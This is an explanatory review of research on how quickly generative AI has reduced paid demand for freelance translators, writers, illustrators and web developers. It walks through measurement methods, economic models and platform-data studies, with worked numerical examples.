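# How fast generative AI has displaced creative workers: freelance markets, translation, illustration and copywriting

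## What displacement means and how its speed is measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a written request. Since 2022, clients and employers have used it for work they used to pay writers, translators, illustrators and designers to do. Displacement is a fall in paid demand for human work because clients or employers use AI instead. It can show up as lost jobs, shorter hours, lower prices or people leaving the occupation. A copywriter whose only client goes bankrupt has lost work, but not because of AI. Displacement is hard to study largely because outside observers can't easily tell whether AI caused a loss of work.

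Economists took an early interest in creative work because its product is usually a digital file, which a machine can deliver as easily as a person can, and because many creative workers sell through freelance platforms that keep dated records of posts, bids and payments. On these platforms, such as Upwork and Fiverr, clients hire remote workers for short, separately priced jobs.

### Tasks, jobs and occupations

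A task is a single piece of work. The resolution behind the international classification of occupations (International Labour Office, 2007) defines a job as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs, for an employer or in self-employment, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks are highly similar. For example, a copywriter at a shoe retailer has a job in the occupation of copywriting, with tasks that include drafting product descriptions, interviewing the product team and chasing approvals.

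AI takes over individual tasks, and the effect on a job depends on the other tasks in it. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews the standard model, in which a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper, but needs every task done before it can sell anything. So automated drafting does not by itself eliminate a retailer's copywriting jobs. It might let two copywriters do the work of three, or make copy so cheap that the retailer orders far more of it. Freelance jobs often contain far fewer tasks. A client who posts a request for twenty product descriptions is buying one task, and once a chatbot does it well enough, no job is left. Such work is substitutable, meaning that a client can get it from an AI tool without hiring the person who used to do it.

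The task model is little help in measuring how fast displacement happens, so researchers have to look at data. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, the model compares the economy before and after a new technology and skips the transition, when workers face unemployment, mismatched skills and slow job searches.

### Where a loss appears first

Suppose a small business that used to pay $60 for a blog post starts using ChatGPT instead of posting its next job. It doesn't cancel any existing work, so the displacement shows up first as fewer job posts, then as fewer contracts within days or weeks. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer* describes Upwork as a spot market where freelancers often complete several projects a month, so monthly records can show a change soon after it happens.

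Hourly rates are harder to interpret. A freelancer may keep the same advertised rate for months while winning fewer jobs, and the average rate can even rise as work disappears. In a hypothetical market with ten one-hour jobs at $20 and ten at $60, if clients gave all the $20 jobs to AI, the average rate would rise from $40 to $60 while total spending fell by a quarter. Real figures could reflect a similar change in the mix of jobs. Upwork's finance chief told CFO Dive that hours per job rose in 2023 while pay per hour did not, and took this as a sign of strong demand. But hours per job would also rise if clients had stopped posting the shortest jobs.

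Prices can fall for several other reasons:

- Translation agencies may switch from ordering fresh translations to ordering post-editing, the correction of a machine translation, usually at a lower rate.
- Buyers may come to treat workers as interchangeable and choose more by price than by skill or record, a change that economists call commoditization.
- In markets for finished works, such as stock images or e-books, cheap new works may enter faster than spending grows, so that each work earns less. This is dilution, and it can happen without any client dismissing anybody.

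Monthly earnings combine the number of contracts, their length and the rate. A drop in earnings therefore shows that a freelancer is worse off on the platform, but not why, and the freelancer may have moved to clients elsewhere. Exits come late because an idle profile is easy to keep and people take side jobs before they give up an occupation. The number of new entrants can change sooner, but it may rise or fall, because poor prospects keep some people away while AI tools let others sell services they could not have offered before.

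Payroll employment is usually the last measure to change. Employment contracts are rigid and cover many tasks at once, so Brookings argues that early use of AI may not show up in conventional employment statistics. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) distinguishes between shrinking a workforce by freezing hiring, by leaving vacancies unfilled when people depart, and by ending jobs. The first two are slow. If an agency with 100 copywriters normally loses 15 a year and stops hiring altogether, its job adverts fall by 100% in the first month, while its payroll falls by 15% over twelve months. Hiring counts can also mislead, because a person who starts and leaves within one quarter adds to both hires and separations but never appears on the quarter-end roster.

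Pay inside firms may barely change. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found in American payroll data that employment adjusted much more than pay. Displacement is also hard to see in national totals. In May 2026, Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, classed fewer than 10% of workers as being in occupations with high AI exposure, so even a steep fall in employment in those occupations would barely change the national total.

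### A calendar of releases

| Date | Release | What changed for buyers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2006 | Google Translate website | Free translation, rough in quality |
| January 2010 and February 2011 | Google Translate apps for Android and iPhone | Translation on a phone |
| November 2016 | Neural machine translation in Google Translate | More fluent output, from a neural network that handles whole sentences |
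| April 2022 | DALL-E 2, from OpenAI | Images from a written description, at first by invitation; open to all from September |
| July 2022 | Midjourney's open beta | A rival image generator that anyone could join |
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion | An image model that anyone could download and adapt |
| 3 October 2022 | NovelAI's image generator | Anime-style pictures by subscription; free copies after a leak on 6 October |
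| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT, from OpenAI | General writing, editing and translation in a chat window |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | A marked step up in text quality |
| October 2023 | DALL-E 3 inside ChatGPT | Images that followed requests more closely |
| September 2024 | o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model | Answers after a long stretch of intermediate working |
| March 2025 | Image generation in GPT-4o | Legible lettering, and editing by conversation |
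| September 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Sharper detail and more reliable editing over several rounds |
| November 2026 | Images 2.6 | Faster generation, finer control and short animations |

Use has grown along with quality. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported more than 3 billion images a week in September 2026, and its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reported 4 billion two months later. Text models have moved from short drafts to long assignments. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of task that leading models complete in half of their attempts doubled about every seven months from 2019, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Meng and Chen disclose that AI agents drafted text, wrote the analysis code and searched the literature for their paper.

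Most studies pick one date from this list and compare the months before and after it. The choice of date affects the measured speed of displacement. Brookings dates both DALL-E 2 and Midjourney to early 2022, when few people had access; a researcher who counted from general access would begin months later and find a faster effect. Frank and colleagues argue that ChatGPT's launch was a jump in public awareness, while AI capability had been rising before it and kept rising afterward. Workers' earnings may also start to fall at a later date, when AI performance passes what economists call an inflection point, the level beyond which further improvement lowers earnings in an occupation rather than raising them. That point need not coincide with a launch.

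### Difference-in-differences

A simple before-and-after comparison goes wrong easily. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, give the example of anime pictures in China, where demand might shift in October anyway because students have started a new term. The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected group over the same period. The second group is the comparison group, and its path stands in for what would have happened without the AI release. In the notation of Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences*, slightly simplified, the estimate is

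$$\hat{\tau} = (\bar{Y}_{\text{affected, after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{affected, before}}) - (\bar{Y}_{\text{comparison, after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{comparison, before}})$$

where each $\bar{Y}$ is an average outcome, such as the number of job posts per month.

Here is an invented case. Writing posts on a platform fall from 1,000 a month to 800 after a chatbot's release. Over the same months posts for comparison work, say video editing, rise from 1,000 to 1,100. The estimate is (800 − 1,000) − (1,100 − 1,000), or −300 posts. Had writing followed the comparison group it would have reached 1,100, so 800 is a relative fall of 27%. The absolute fall is 20%. Both numbers are right, and they answer different questions: the first estimates what AI did, the second describes what writers lived through. Many papers work in logarithms, where the same data give a coefficient of −0.318, which a hasty reader will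 turn into 32%. (The correct conversion is $e^{-0.318} - 1$, which is −27% again.)

A relative fall can occur without an absolute one. If writing posts had stayed at 1,000 while comparison posts rose to 1,100, the method would still show a 9% loss. In an American household survey, Meng and Chen found that young people's employment in exposed jobs dropped relative to other groups while its absolute level hardly changed.

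The estimate is causal only if the two groups have parallel trends, meaning that without the release their outcomes would have changed by the same amount. Researchers cannot observe this, so they check whether the groups moved together before the release. Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often have low statistical power, so passing one does not prove the assumption. The check failed for British job adverts, where *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) found that more exposed occupations were already on a different path before ChatGPT. The paper treated the later figures as a description of when the series changed direction.

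The release must also have had no effect before its date, and it must not affect the comparison group. The second requirement is hard to meet on a freelance platform, where workers and clients move between categories. Any effect on the comparison group can bias the estimate in either direction. If 50 of the 100 extra video-editing posts in the invented case came from clients who had saved money on writing, the comparison group would have reached only 1,050 without AI, and the true loss is 24%. If instead AI was already doing some video editing, and video-editing posts would otherwise have reached 1,200, the true loss is 33%.

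Staggered releases also make displacement harder to measure. Image generators reached designers some months before ChatGPT reached writers, so a study that uses designers as the comparison group for writers in 2023 compares two affected groups. Roth and colleagues list this among the "forbidden" comparisons because it can distort the result and even reverse its sign.

The NovelAI leak comes closer to meeting the conditions than most events. Hackers published the model without warning three days after the service opened, it drew only anime-style pictures, and people in China had had little access to such tools before. Zhang and colleagues could therefore compare anime orders with wallpaper orders on one platform. ChatGPT's release doesn't allow such a clean comparison, because it reached nearly every kind of office work on the same day. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on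 Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) uses November 2022 as the starting date for all occupations and identifies that assumption as a potential concern.

### What else changed in 2022 and 2023

On 16 March 2022, the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time in more than three years. By 26 July 2023, it had raised its target range to 5.25–5.5% (Federal Reserve, 2023). Higher borrowing costs make firms cautious about hiring and discretionary spending, and US job openings peaked in March 2022 (Fortune, 2025), eight months before ChatGPT's release.

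Researchers dispute how much of the later weakness this explains. Using unemployment insurance records, Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022. Once they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, they found no significant additional effect after ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. But they concede that under their strictest controls the decline among young workers becomes significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably contributed to the earlier part of the decline. The unemployment records cover 22 broad occupational groups, which are too coarse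 to isolate copywriters or illustrators. Frank and colleagues' findings are therefore a better reason to distrust national before-and-after charts than to dismiss a narrow comparison between two kinds of freelance work.

Growth on freelance platforms was also slowing after the pandemic. PYMNTS's *Macro Pressures Flatten Upwork Volumes as Larger Clients Face Budget Constraints* reported that client spending on Upwork, which had at one point grown by more than 50% a year, was flat at $1 billion in the first quarter of 2023. In its *Q1 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2023), Upwork blamed the economy, citing technology layoffs and hiring freezes among its clients. The layoffs were real, but Upwork was promoting generative AI as an opportunity in the same letter, so it had little reason to name AI as another cause.

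The letter also announced a fee change whose effect on prices could be mistaken for an effect of AI. On 3 May 2023, Upwork replaced its tiered freelancer fees, which ran as high as 20%, with a flat 10%. A freelancer who had charged $100 and kept $80 could now charge $89 and keep the same amount. Prices could therefore fall by 11% without AI playing any part or the freelancer earning less.

Difference-in-differences removes only the part of these shocks that hit both groups equally. If firms cut marketing copy before they cut video editing, the method will count the gap as displacement. Remote work raises the same difficulty. *Nine Raters, One Index* found a correlation of 0.82 across British occupations between AI exposure and suitability for working from home, which makes the two almost impossible to separate.

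### Exposure scores and member surveys

To decide which workers count as affected, many studies use an exposure score, which estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up and is not based on observed job losses. Most scores start from O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. Experts, workers or an AI model rate each task, and researchers combine the ratings into one figure per occupation. In the most widely used version, by Eloundou and colleagues, a task counts fully if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. In one common variant, it counts by half if that would require additional software. According to Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, such scores take current ways of working as fixed, leave out costs and the likelihood of adoption, and rest on opinion, and researchers disagree on whether a high score means that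 an occupation will shrink or only change.

Surveys by unions and professional societies cover work that doesn't go through platforms, such as a translator's direct clients or an illustrator's book commissions. Most are opt-in, meaning the organization invites every member and counts whoever replies. People who have lost work have more reason to reply, so these surveys can overstate losses. In a hypothetical society of 10,000 translators, 1,000 have lost work to AI. If half of those 1,000 reply but only a tenth of the other members do, 500 of the 1,400 replies will report a loss. The survey would put the share who lost work at 36%, though it is actually 10%.

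The survey can also understate losses, because translators who have left the trade have probably stopped paying their membership dues, and they may have lost the most. Respondents also have to guess at causes, since clients who stop calling rarely explain why. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note a related problem: when workers rate how far machines could do their tasks, fear of losing the job or ignorance of what AI can do may bias their answers in either direction. A larger sample does not fix these problems. A survey is more informative when it draws members at random, follows the same people over several years, including those who quit, and asks about their income as well as what they think changed it.

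## Why a better tool can first help workers and then replace them

An AI tool that does half of a freelancer's work can leave that freelancer with more paid work or less. Much depends on how many more jobs clients buy when each job costs less.

### Price elasticity

Suppose writers on a platform complete 100 product guides a month, and each guide takes 10 hours and costs $400, for a total of 1,000 paid hours. AI then halves the time to 5 hours, and competition between writers halves the price to $200. If clients still order 100 guides, paid hours fall to 500. If they order 150, the writers finish more guides but work only 750 hours. Paid hours return to 1,000 only if clients order 200.

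Economists call this response price elasticity: roughly, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, turns it into a rule. Let $A$ be output per worker, $w$ the wage and $D(p)$ the quantity that clients buy at price $p$. If competition keeps the price at $w/A$, employment is $L = D(w/A)/A$, and

$$\frac{d \ln L}{d \ln A} = \varepsilon - 1$$

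where $\varepsilon$ is the price elasticity. Above 1, a better tool adds jobs in the occupation. Below 1, it removes them. With an elasticity of 0.5, clients in the example would order 141 guides and writers would work 707 hours. With 1.5, they would order 283 guides, for 1,414 hours.

Elasticity can change as a product gets cheaper. In American cotton textiles, output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills hired more workers. Bessen's VoxEU article *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment* explains why that ended. In the early 1800s the average adult had one set of clothing and wanted more, but by the mid-twentieth century most people had full closets and bought little extra cloth when prices fell. American makers of broadwoven textiles employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958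 and 16,000 in 2011, although Bessen attributes some of that loss to trade. Demand for some creative work is limited in the same way. A retailer with 5,000 products needs about 5,000 descriptions however cheap they become, while a small museum that never translated its wall texts might do so at half the price.

Even modest productivity gains can reduce the total hours of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts typical gains in real workplaces at 15–30%. If that means 15–30% more output per hour, clients have to buy 15–30% more to keep total hours level.

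Bessen's rule rests on two assumptions that fit freelance platforms poorly. The first is that the price falls as far as the cost. If the writers in the example cut their price only to $300, they earn $60 an hour instead of $40, but clients will order 200 guides only if the elasticity is about 2.4. The second is that a person still does part of every job. A client who gets the whole guide from a chatbot may buy far more writing but no human hours. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) sets two conditions for cheaper production to raise demand for people: clients must respond strongly to price, and technology must be hard to substitute for labor.

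*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) shows how much the second condition matters by simulating a labor market in which firms can fill whole positions with AI. At a demand elasticity of 1.5, where Bessen's rule predicts more jobs, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, mostly because firms hired fewer people. At an elasticity of 4, it rose by 0.7 points. AI did about a third of the work in both cases.

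### The inflection point model

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026) built a model in which AI helps freelancers and takes away their clients at the same time. They set out the algebra in a 2025 conference paper, *AI and Freelancers*.

The model is a Cournot competition, a standard setup in which sellers of an identical service each decide how much to sell, and the price settles where clients buy all of it. There are $n$ freelancers. AI performance, $a$, is the share of the tasks in a job that AI can complete, from 0 to 1. It enters in two places:

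$$\text{cost per job} = (1-a)c \qquad\qquad p = S(a) - b\sum_i q_i$$

Here $c$ is the cost of doing a job without AI, $q_i$ is the number of jobs that freelancer $i$ does, and $b$ is how far the price drops with each extra job on the market. $S(a)$ is the market potential, the level from which the price falls as jobs are added. It shrinks as AI improves, because more clients use the tool themselves.

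Each freelancer picks the number of jobs that brings the most profit, given what the others do. Since everyone has the same tool, rivals expand too, which pushes the price down and hands much of the saving to clients. In equilibrium each freelancer does

$$q^* = \frac{S(a) - (1-a)c}{(n+1)b}$$

jobs and makes a profit of $b(q^*)^2$. A small improvement in AI cuts the cost of a job at the rate $c$ and lowers the market potential at the rate $-S'(a)$. While the saving is larger, jobs and profit rise. The inflection point $a^*$ is where the two are equal, $S'(a^*) = -c$, and beyond it each improvement leaves freelancers with fewer jobs and less profit.

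Invented numbers make the path easier to see. Take nine freelancers, $c = 40$, $b = 1$ and $S(a) = 100 - 80a^2$.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Cost per job | Price per job | Jobs per freelancer | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40 | $46.00 | 6.0 | $276 | $36 |
| 25% | $30 | $36.50 | 6.5 | $237 | $42 |
| 50% | $20 | $26.00 | 6.0 | $156 | $36 |
| 75% | $10 | $14.50 | 4.5 | $65 | $20 |
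| 100% | $0 | $2.00 | 2.0 | $4 | $4 |

The inflection point is at 25%. By 50% freelancers are back where they started, and after that they lose ground quickly. If only one of the nine used AI at the 25% stage, that freelancer would do 14.5 jobs and the others 4.5 each, so an early adopter can have a very good year even when the group as a whole gains almost nothing.

Unlike profit, revenue falls from the start in the table, and Qiao and colleagues note that it can decline before the inflection point. Their model counts lower costs as a gain. For a freelancer, the saving is mostly time, which adds to income only if someone buys it.

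By the equation $S'(a^*) = -c$, the turning point $a^*$ comes at a higher level of AI performance when work is expensive to do by hand, because each task that AI takes over saves the freelancer more. It comes at a lower level when clients are quick to do the work themselves. The number of competitors does not appear in the equation, so a crowded market turns at the same level of AI performance, although its profits are thinner.

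The model's single turning point follows largely from its assumptions. Qiao and colleagues assume that clients leave slowly at first and then faster and faster, which they plausibly attribute to word of mouth, shared know-how and specialized software. They also assume that the first improvements to the tool help freelancers more than they hurt them, and that the last ones do the reverse. If clients left immediately, freelancers would have no period of gains. If departures slowed after the clients keenest to switch had gone, freelancers could start gaining again. The model also holds the number of freelancers fixed and treats them as interchangeable. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) reports that freelancers in Upwork's more exposed categories have become more interchangeable since ChatGPT's release.

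### Translators and web developers after ChatGPT

To test the model, Qiao and colleagues used work histories from one large freelance platform to compare translators and web developers with construction designers, whose work ChatGPT could barely affect. They compared May–October 2022 with January–October 2023, leaving out the two months around ChatGPT's release, and kept only freelancers who had accepted a job before November 2022. They then matched workers with similar experience, prices, ratings and numbers of past jobs. This left 2,276 workers in the translation comparison and 3,139 in the web development comparison.

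Translators accepted 9.0% fewer translation jobs a month after the release, relative to the construction designers, and earned 29.7% less from them. Web developers accepted 6.4% more jobs and earned 66.5% more. Other ways of running the comparison gave the same directions but smaller effects:

| Method | Translators: jobs | Translators: earnings | Web developers: jobs | Web developers: earnings |
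|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched workers | −9.0% | −29.7% | +6.4% | +66.5% |
| Matched workers, allowing each market its own trend | −6.2% | −24.2% | +4.3% | +46.5% |
| Larger sample, reweighted instead of matched | −4.0% | −11.6% | +3.6% | +32.7% |

Translators had lost about 7% of jobs by January 2023, and the loss reached 13% in September. The developers' gain came immediately and then changed little.

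Experienced translators, those with an above-median number of past jobs, lost about 14% of their monthly jobs, against 4% for the rest. ChatGPT may have erased the advantage of experience, or these translators may have foreseen its effect and left; the records don't show which. Among web developers, experience made no difference, but American developers gained about 16% and the others about 6%.

The earnings percentages are less reliable than the job counts. In about four-fifths of the months in the full sample, a freelancer accepted no job in their main field. Zero has no logarithm, so Qiao and colleagues must have adjusted the zeros before taking logs. They may, for example, have added one to every month's job count and $1 to every month's earnings. In that case, if eight months in every hundred went from no job to a single $600 job, the coefficients would be about 0.06 for jobs and 0.51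 for earnings, almost exactly the published figures for web developers. But average earnings would have risen by only $48 a month, or 12% of the full sample's mean of $392.

The job counts are also a better test of the theory than translators' earnings, which can fall before AI reaches the inflection point. A drop in the number of jobs shows that AI has passed that point, if the model is right and AI caused the drop.

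### Weaknesses of the test

Before looking at the results, the researchers had to decide which side of the point each occupation was on. One of them explains in Rui (2023), *AI and Jobs*, that existing evidence suggested AI had probably passed the point for translation but not for web development, so ChatGPT should hurt translators and help developers. This prediction has some value because it could have failed, but the researchers based it on a judgment about what ChatGPT could do, without measuring $a$ or $S(a)$. The exposure index that Qiao and colleagues consulted didn't settle which side each occupation was on either, since it rated both as far more exposed than construction design.

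Two occupations are too few to establish a general rule, but the conference paper adds nine more markets. Business writing lost jobs, as translation did, with a fall of 7.6%, while the other eight markets gained. Some of those gains are hard to attribute to ChatGPT. Marketing and photography freelancers accepted over a fifth more jobs relative to construction designers, but ChatGPT is little help in taking photographs. A likelier explanation is that rising interest rates reduced the work available to construction designers. If rates cut construction design jobs by 6%, that would account for the web developers' entire gain, and it would mean that translators lost more than the estimate shows. Construction designers and the freelancers compared with them had followed similar trends before ChatGPT's release, but six months of earlier data is too little to rule this out.

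GPT-4's release in March 2023 allowed another test of the model, under which a market can go from gains to losses as AI improves but never back. Information security freelancers, for example, gained 11% in jobs after ChatGPT and then lost 6% after GPT-4. None of the eleven markets went from losses to gains, but this is limited support for the model because only translation and writing had started with losses. Most of the estimated GPT-4 effects were also too small to distinguish from zero.

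Another study of the same period found the opposite for developers. It used 1.4 million job listings from July 2021 to July 2023 and estimated that posts for software and web developers fell by 20.6% relative to manual-intensive work, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Both results could be true. The studies use different comparison groups, and clients may have posted fewer jobs while established freelancers, the only ones in Qiao and colleagues' sample, won a larger share of them. But if that larger share explains why those developers did well, the inflection point model is wrong about the cause, because they gained work that others lost in a shrinking market.

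Even if the model is sound, nobody can use it to predict the inflection point, because that would require knowing how many clients will leave at a level of AI performance that doesn't exist yet. Rui adds that organizations adopt AI at different speeds, so one occupation can be in different phases at different employers or in different regions at the same time. For example, a translator may have passed the inflection point with one client but not with another.

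### Web development in 2026

ChatGPT appeared to help web developers in 2023 because it could check code and look up functions but couldn't deliver a working site, so clients still needed a developer. Qiao and colleagues warned that it might eventually replace programmers. Coding agents, which write, run and correct software with little supervision, have since removed much of the need for a developer. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) examines what happens when customers use such agents to build their own software. In the model's terms, each customer who does so reduces market potential.

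Evidence on demand for developers is mixed. The same paper cites job adverts showing a weaker market for junior software roles, but cautions that adverts also respond to general hiring conditions. *From Producing to Validating* (2026), relying on earlier research, lists coding, content writing and image generation as the areas where freelance demand has dropped most. However, Upwork's *In-Demand Skills 2026* reports that "vibe coding", or building software by describing it to an AI, has not replaced the need to hire freelancers for web design and development. Upwork earns fees from such hiring, and its evidence is a ranking of the most requested skills. A skill can keep its rank while the number of jobs falls, as long as demand for the skills below it falls too.

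*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), which compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026, suggests that freelancers may lose the activities that people readily do in ChatGPT and keep a larger role in specialized implementation. A restaurant owner can now get a five-page site from an agent in an afternoon, so that work has probably passed the inflection point. But a shop owner who uses an agent to connect the shop's website to its old stock database may not be able to tell whether the result is safe to use. A developer with an agent can do that job faster and may still gain from a better tool. The 2023 estimate is therefore poor evidence that AI still helps web developers as a whole.

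## Freelance platforms in the first year after release

Qiao and colleagues followed established freelancers in eleven markets. Four other studies of the same period covered a wider range of freelance work, and their estimates of the loss range from 2% of jobs for writers in general to 59% of job posts for people who write "About us" pages. The estimates differ mostly because the researchers counted different things and compared them with different baselines.

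### What the four studies measured

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses the work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. It compares writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers in less affected occupations, excluding designers and artists. After ChatGPT's release, the writing group got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less. In a second comparison, freelancers in design, image editing and art got 2.1% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less after OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022.

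Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) studied 1.4 million job posts from clients in *Who is AI replacing?*, the source of the figure for developers that The Decoder reported. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to posts for work that depends on manual skills. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived.

For *Winners and losers of generative AI* (2025), Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues sorted more than 3 million job posts from an unnamed platform into 116 clusters by the skills clients listed. GPT-4o and the researchers then judged what a language model could have done for each cluster in November 2022. They classed 12 clusters, mostly writing and translation, as substitutable because a person without expertise could have used the model to produce work of similar quality. They classed another 59 as complementary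 because an expert could have used it to work at least twice as fast, but an amateur still could not have done the job well. The remaining 45 served as the comparison group. Substitutable posts fell by 24% relative to that group, and complementary posts as a whole did not change measurably.

*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used the fullest records, covering about 1.6 million job posts, 42 million bids and the resulting payments. It divided the platform into submarkets of jobs requiring similar skills, and the latest version uses an exposure score to decide which of the 1,082 submarkets ChatGPT affected. Those submarkets had 20% fewer posts, 15% fewer bids and 27% less money paid than the others.

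| Study | Period | What it counts | Affected work | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Jan 2022–Apr 2023 | Jobs and earnings per freelancer | Writing, editing, proofreading | −2% jobs, −5.2% earnings |
| Demirci and colleagues | Jul 2021–Jul 2023 | Job posts | Writing and coding | −21% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Sep 2021–Aug 2023 | Job posts per cluster | 12 clusters, mostly writing and translation | −24% |
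| Liu and colleagues | Sep 2021–Aug 2023 | Posts, bids and payments per submarket | About 85% of submarkets | −20% posts, −27% payments |

### Jobs per freelancer

The 2% is the hardest of these figures to interpret. Freelancers got no job in 82% of the monthly observations in Hui and colleagues' main sample. The researchers handled these zeros with the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but maps 0 to 0.

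Suppose that 12 of every 100 writers get one job each in a month before ChatGPT's release, and that 10.8 do afterward. The writers have lost 10% of their jobs. But the function turns one job into 0.88, so the average transformed value across all 100 writers drops by 0.012 × 0.88, or about 0.01. Anyone who reads that drop as a percentage will report a loss of 1%.

The real data show the same pattern. A writer's chance of getting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about a tenth of the usual chance according to Hui and colleagues. Writers who did get work took 4.7% fewer jobs. Combined, the two declines mean roughly 14% fewer jobs. This estimate is rough because the writers who still found work may have differed from those who stopped finding it, but it brings the study's result much closer to those of the studies that count job posts.

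The earnings estimate is less reliable. Hui and colleagues adjust for each freelancer's ratings, past income and number of earlier jobs, all of which ChatGPT could have changed. Without those adjustments, the fall in earnings is 3.5%, which could be due to chance. Their sample may also understate the damage, because they downloaded the profiles in April 2023 and so missed anyone who had closed an account by then.

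Job posts are also an imperfect measure, because a client can post a job and hire nobody. In an earlier version of their paper, Liu and colleagues found that posts in affected submarkets fell by 21% and completed jobs by only 12%. Yet the share of posts that led to a completed job hardly changed, so the two falls were probably closer in size than these estimates. The researchers added one to every count before taking logarithms, which understates percentage losses in small submarkets. For example, a fall from three jobs to two is a loss of a third, but adding one to each count makes it a fall from four to three, which is a loss of a quarter.

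### Growth in other work

A large part of the 24% fall in Teutloff and colleagues' substitutable clusters is growth elsewhere. Their regression gives a change of +0.16 in the logarithm of weekly posts for the unaffected clusters, and a further −0.28 for the substitutable ones. Take a cluster of each kind that had 100 posts a week before ChatGPT's release:

- The unaffected cluster rises to 117 posts, because $e^{0.16} = 1.17$.
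- The substitutable cluster would also have reached 117 if it had kept pace.
- It actually has 89 posts, because $e^{0.16 - 0.28} = 0.89$. That is 24% below 117 and 11% below 100.

Teutloff and colleagues report that posts for writers and translators fell 7% in absolute terms and either 24% or 25% in relative terms, as the paper gives both figures. They calculated the 7% by adding −24% and +17%, but percentage changes have to be multiplied, which gives a fall of 11%. For every 100 posts before the change, there were therefore 11 fewer afterward, and 28 fewer than there would have been if posts for writers and translators had shared in the 17% growth.

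The other 17 posts count as displacement only if demand for writing would also have grown without generative AI. Some evidence suggests it would have. The groups had followed similar paths before November 2022, and the researchers found no effect when they tested a false release date of 30 May 2022. But some of the 17% growth may have come from clients moving money they saved on writing to other work. Teutloff and colleagues also mention that American employers were short of staff at the time, which could have brought more work to the platform, although they see no reason why it would have favored the unaffected clusters.

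The regression also gives every cluster the same weight, however few posts it has. The 24% therefore describes a typical substitutable cluster, and the total number of posts across those clusters could have fallen by a different percentage.

Hui and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound, because ChatGPT could also do some of the work in their comparison group. Liu and colleagues classed about 85% of submarkets as affected, so their 20% figure averages work that ChatGPT could do well with work that it could barely help with. When they moved the cut-off for "affected" slightly up or down, the fall in posts outside programming stayed between 18% and 20%.

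### The largest losses

The figures above 50% come from single clusters. These are some of the estimates that Teutloff and colleagues give, each relative to the unaffected clusters:

| Cluster | Change in posts |
|---|---|
| "About us" pages | −59% |
| Writing for real estate | −52% |
| Translation, Western European languages | −23% |
| Blog content | −20% |
| Machine learning | +24% or +29% |
| AI-powered chatbots | +179% |

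(The abstract gives 24% for machine learning, and the results section gives 29%.)

The order makes sense because an "About us" page is short and formulaic, and the client already knows the facts. Fiction, editing, scripts for explainer videos, and Spanish translation and localization showed no significant decline. Translation to or from languages such as Arabic and Hebrew also held up better than Western European translation, in line with ChatGPT's weaker performance in those languages.

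The exact sizes of the effects are less reliable than their order. Teutloff and colleagues estimated effects for 71 clusters, and the most extreme of so many noisy estimates will usually overstate the true effect, because random error helps put a cluster at the bottom. Some clusters may also have been shrinking or growing before ChatGPT, even though the groups as a whole were not diverging. Blog content is a better guide to ordinary writing work than "About us" pages, because it was the largest cluster and its 20% estimate is close to the averages in the other studies of posts.

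### Short jobs and beginners

The losses were heaviest in short jobs. Clients on the platform state how long they expect a job to last, and Teutloff and colleagues estimated the effect for each length separately. Adding their coefficients together also gives the absolute change in a typical substitutable cluster:

| Expected length | Relative to unaffected clusters | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|
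| Up to 3 weeks | −25% | −16% |
| 3–9 weeks | −13% | 0% |
| 9–18 weeks | −11% | +7% |
| 18–52 weeks | −6% | 0% |

Only the first relative fall is statistically significant. In absolute terms, clients posted fewer short writing and translation jobs and about as many long ones as before. Teutloff and colleagues describe the result as a shift from short gigs to longer projects, but there is little sign that the work moved. The pattern fits the idea that AI most easily replaces jobs made up of a single task.

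Cheap jobs suffered more too. Liu and colleagues found that posts fell by 26% in low-budget submarkets and 17% in high-budget ones.

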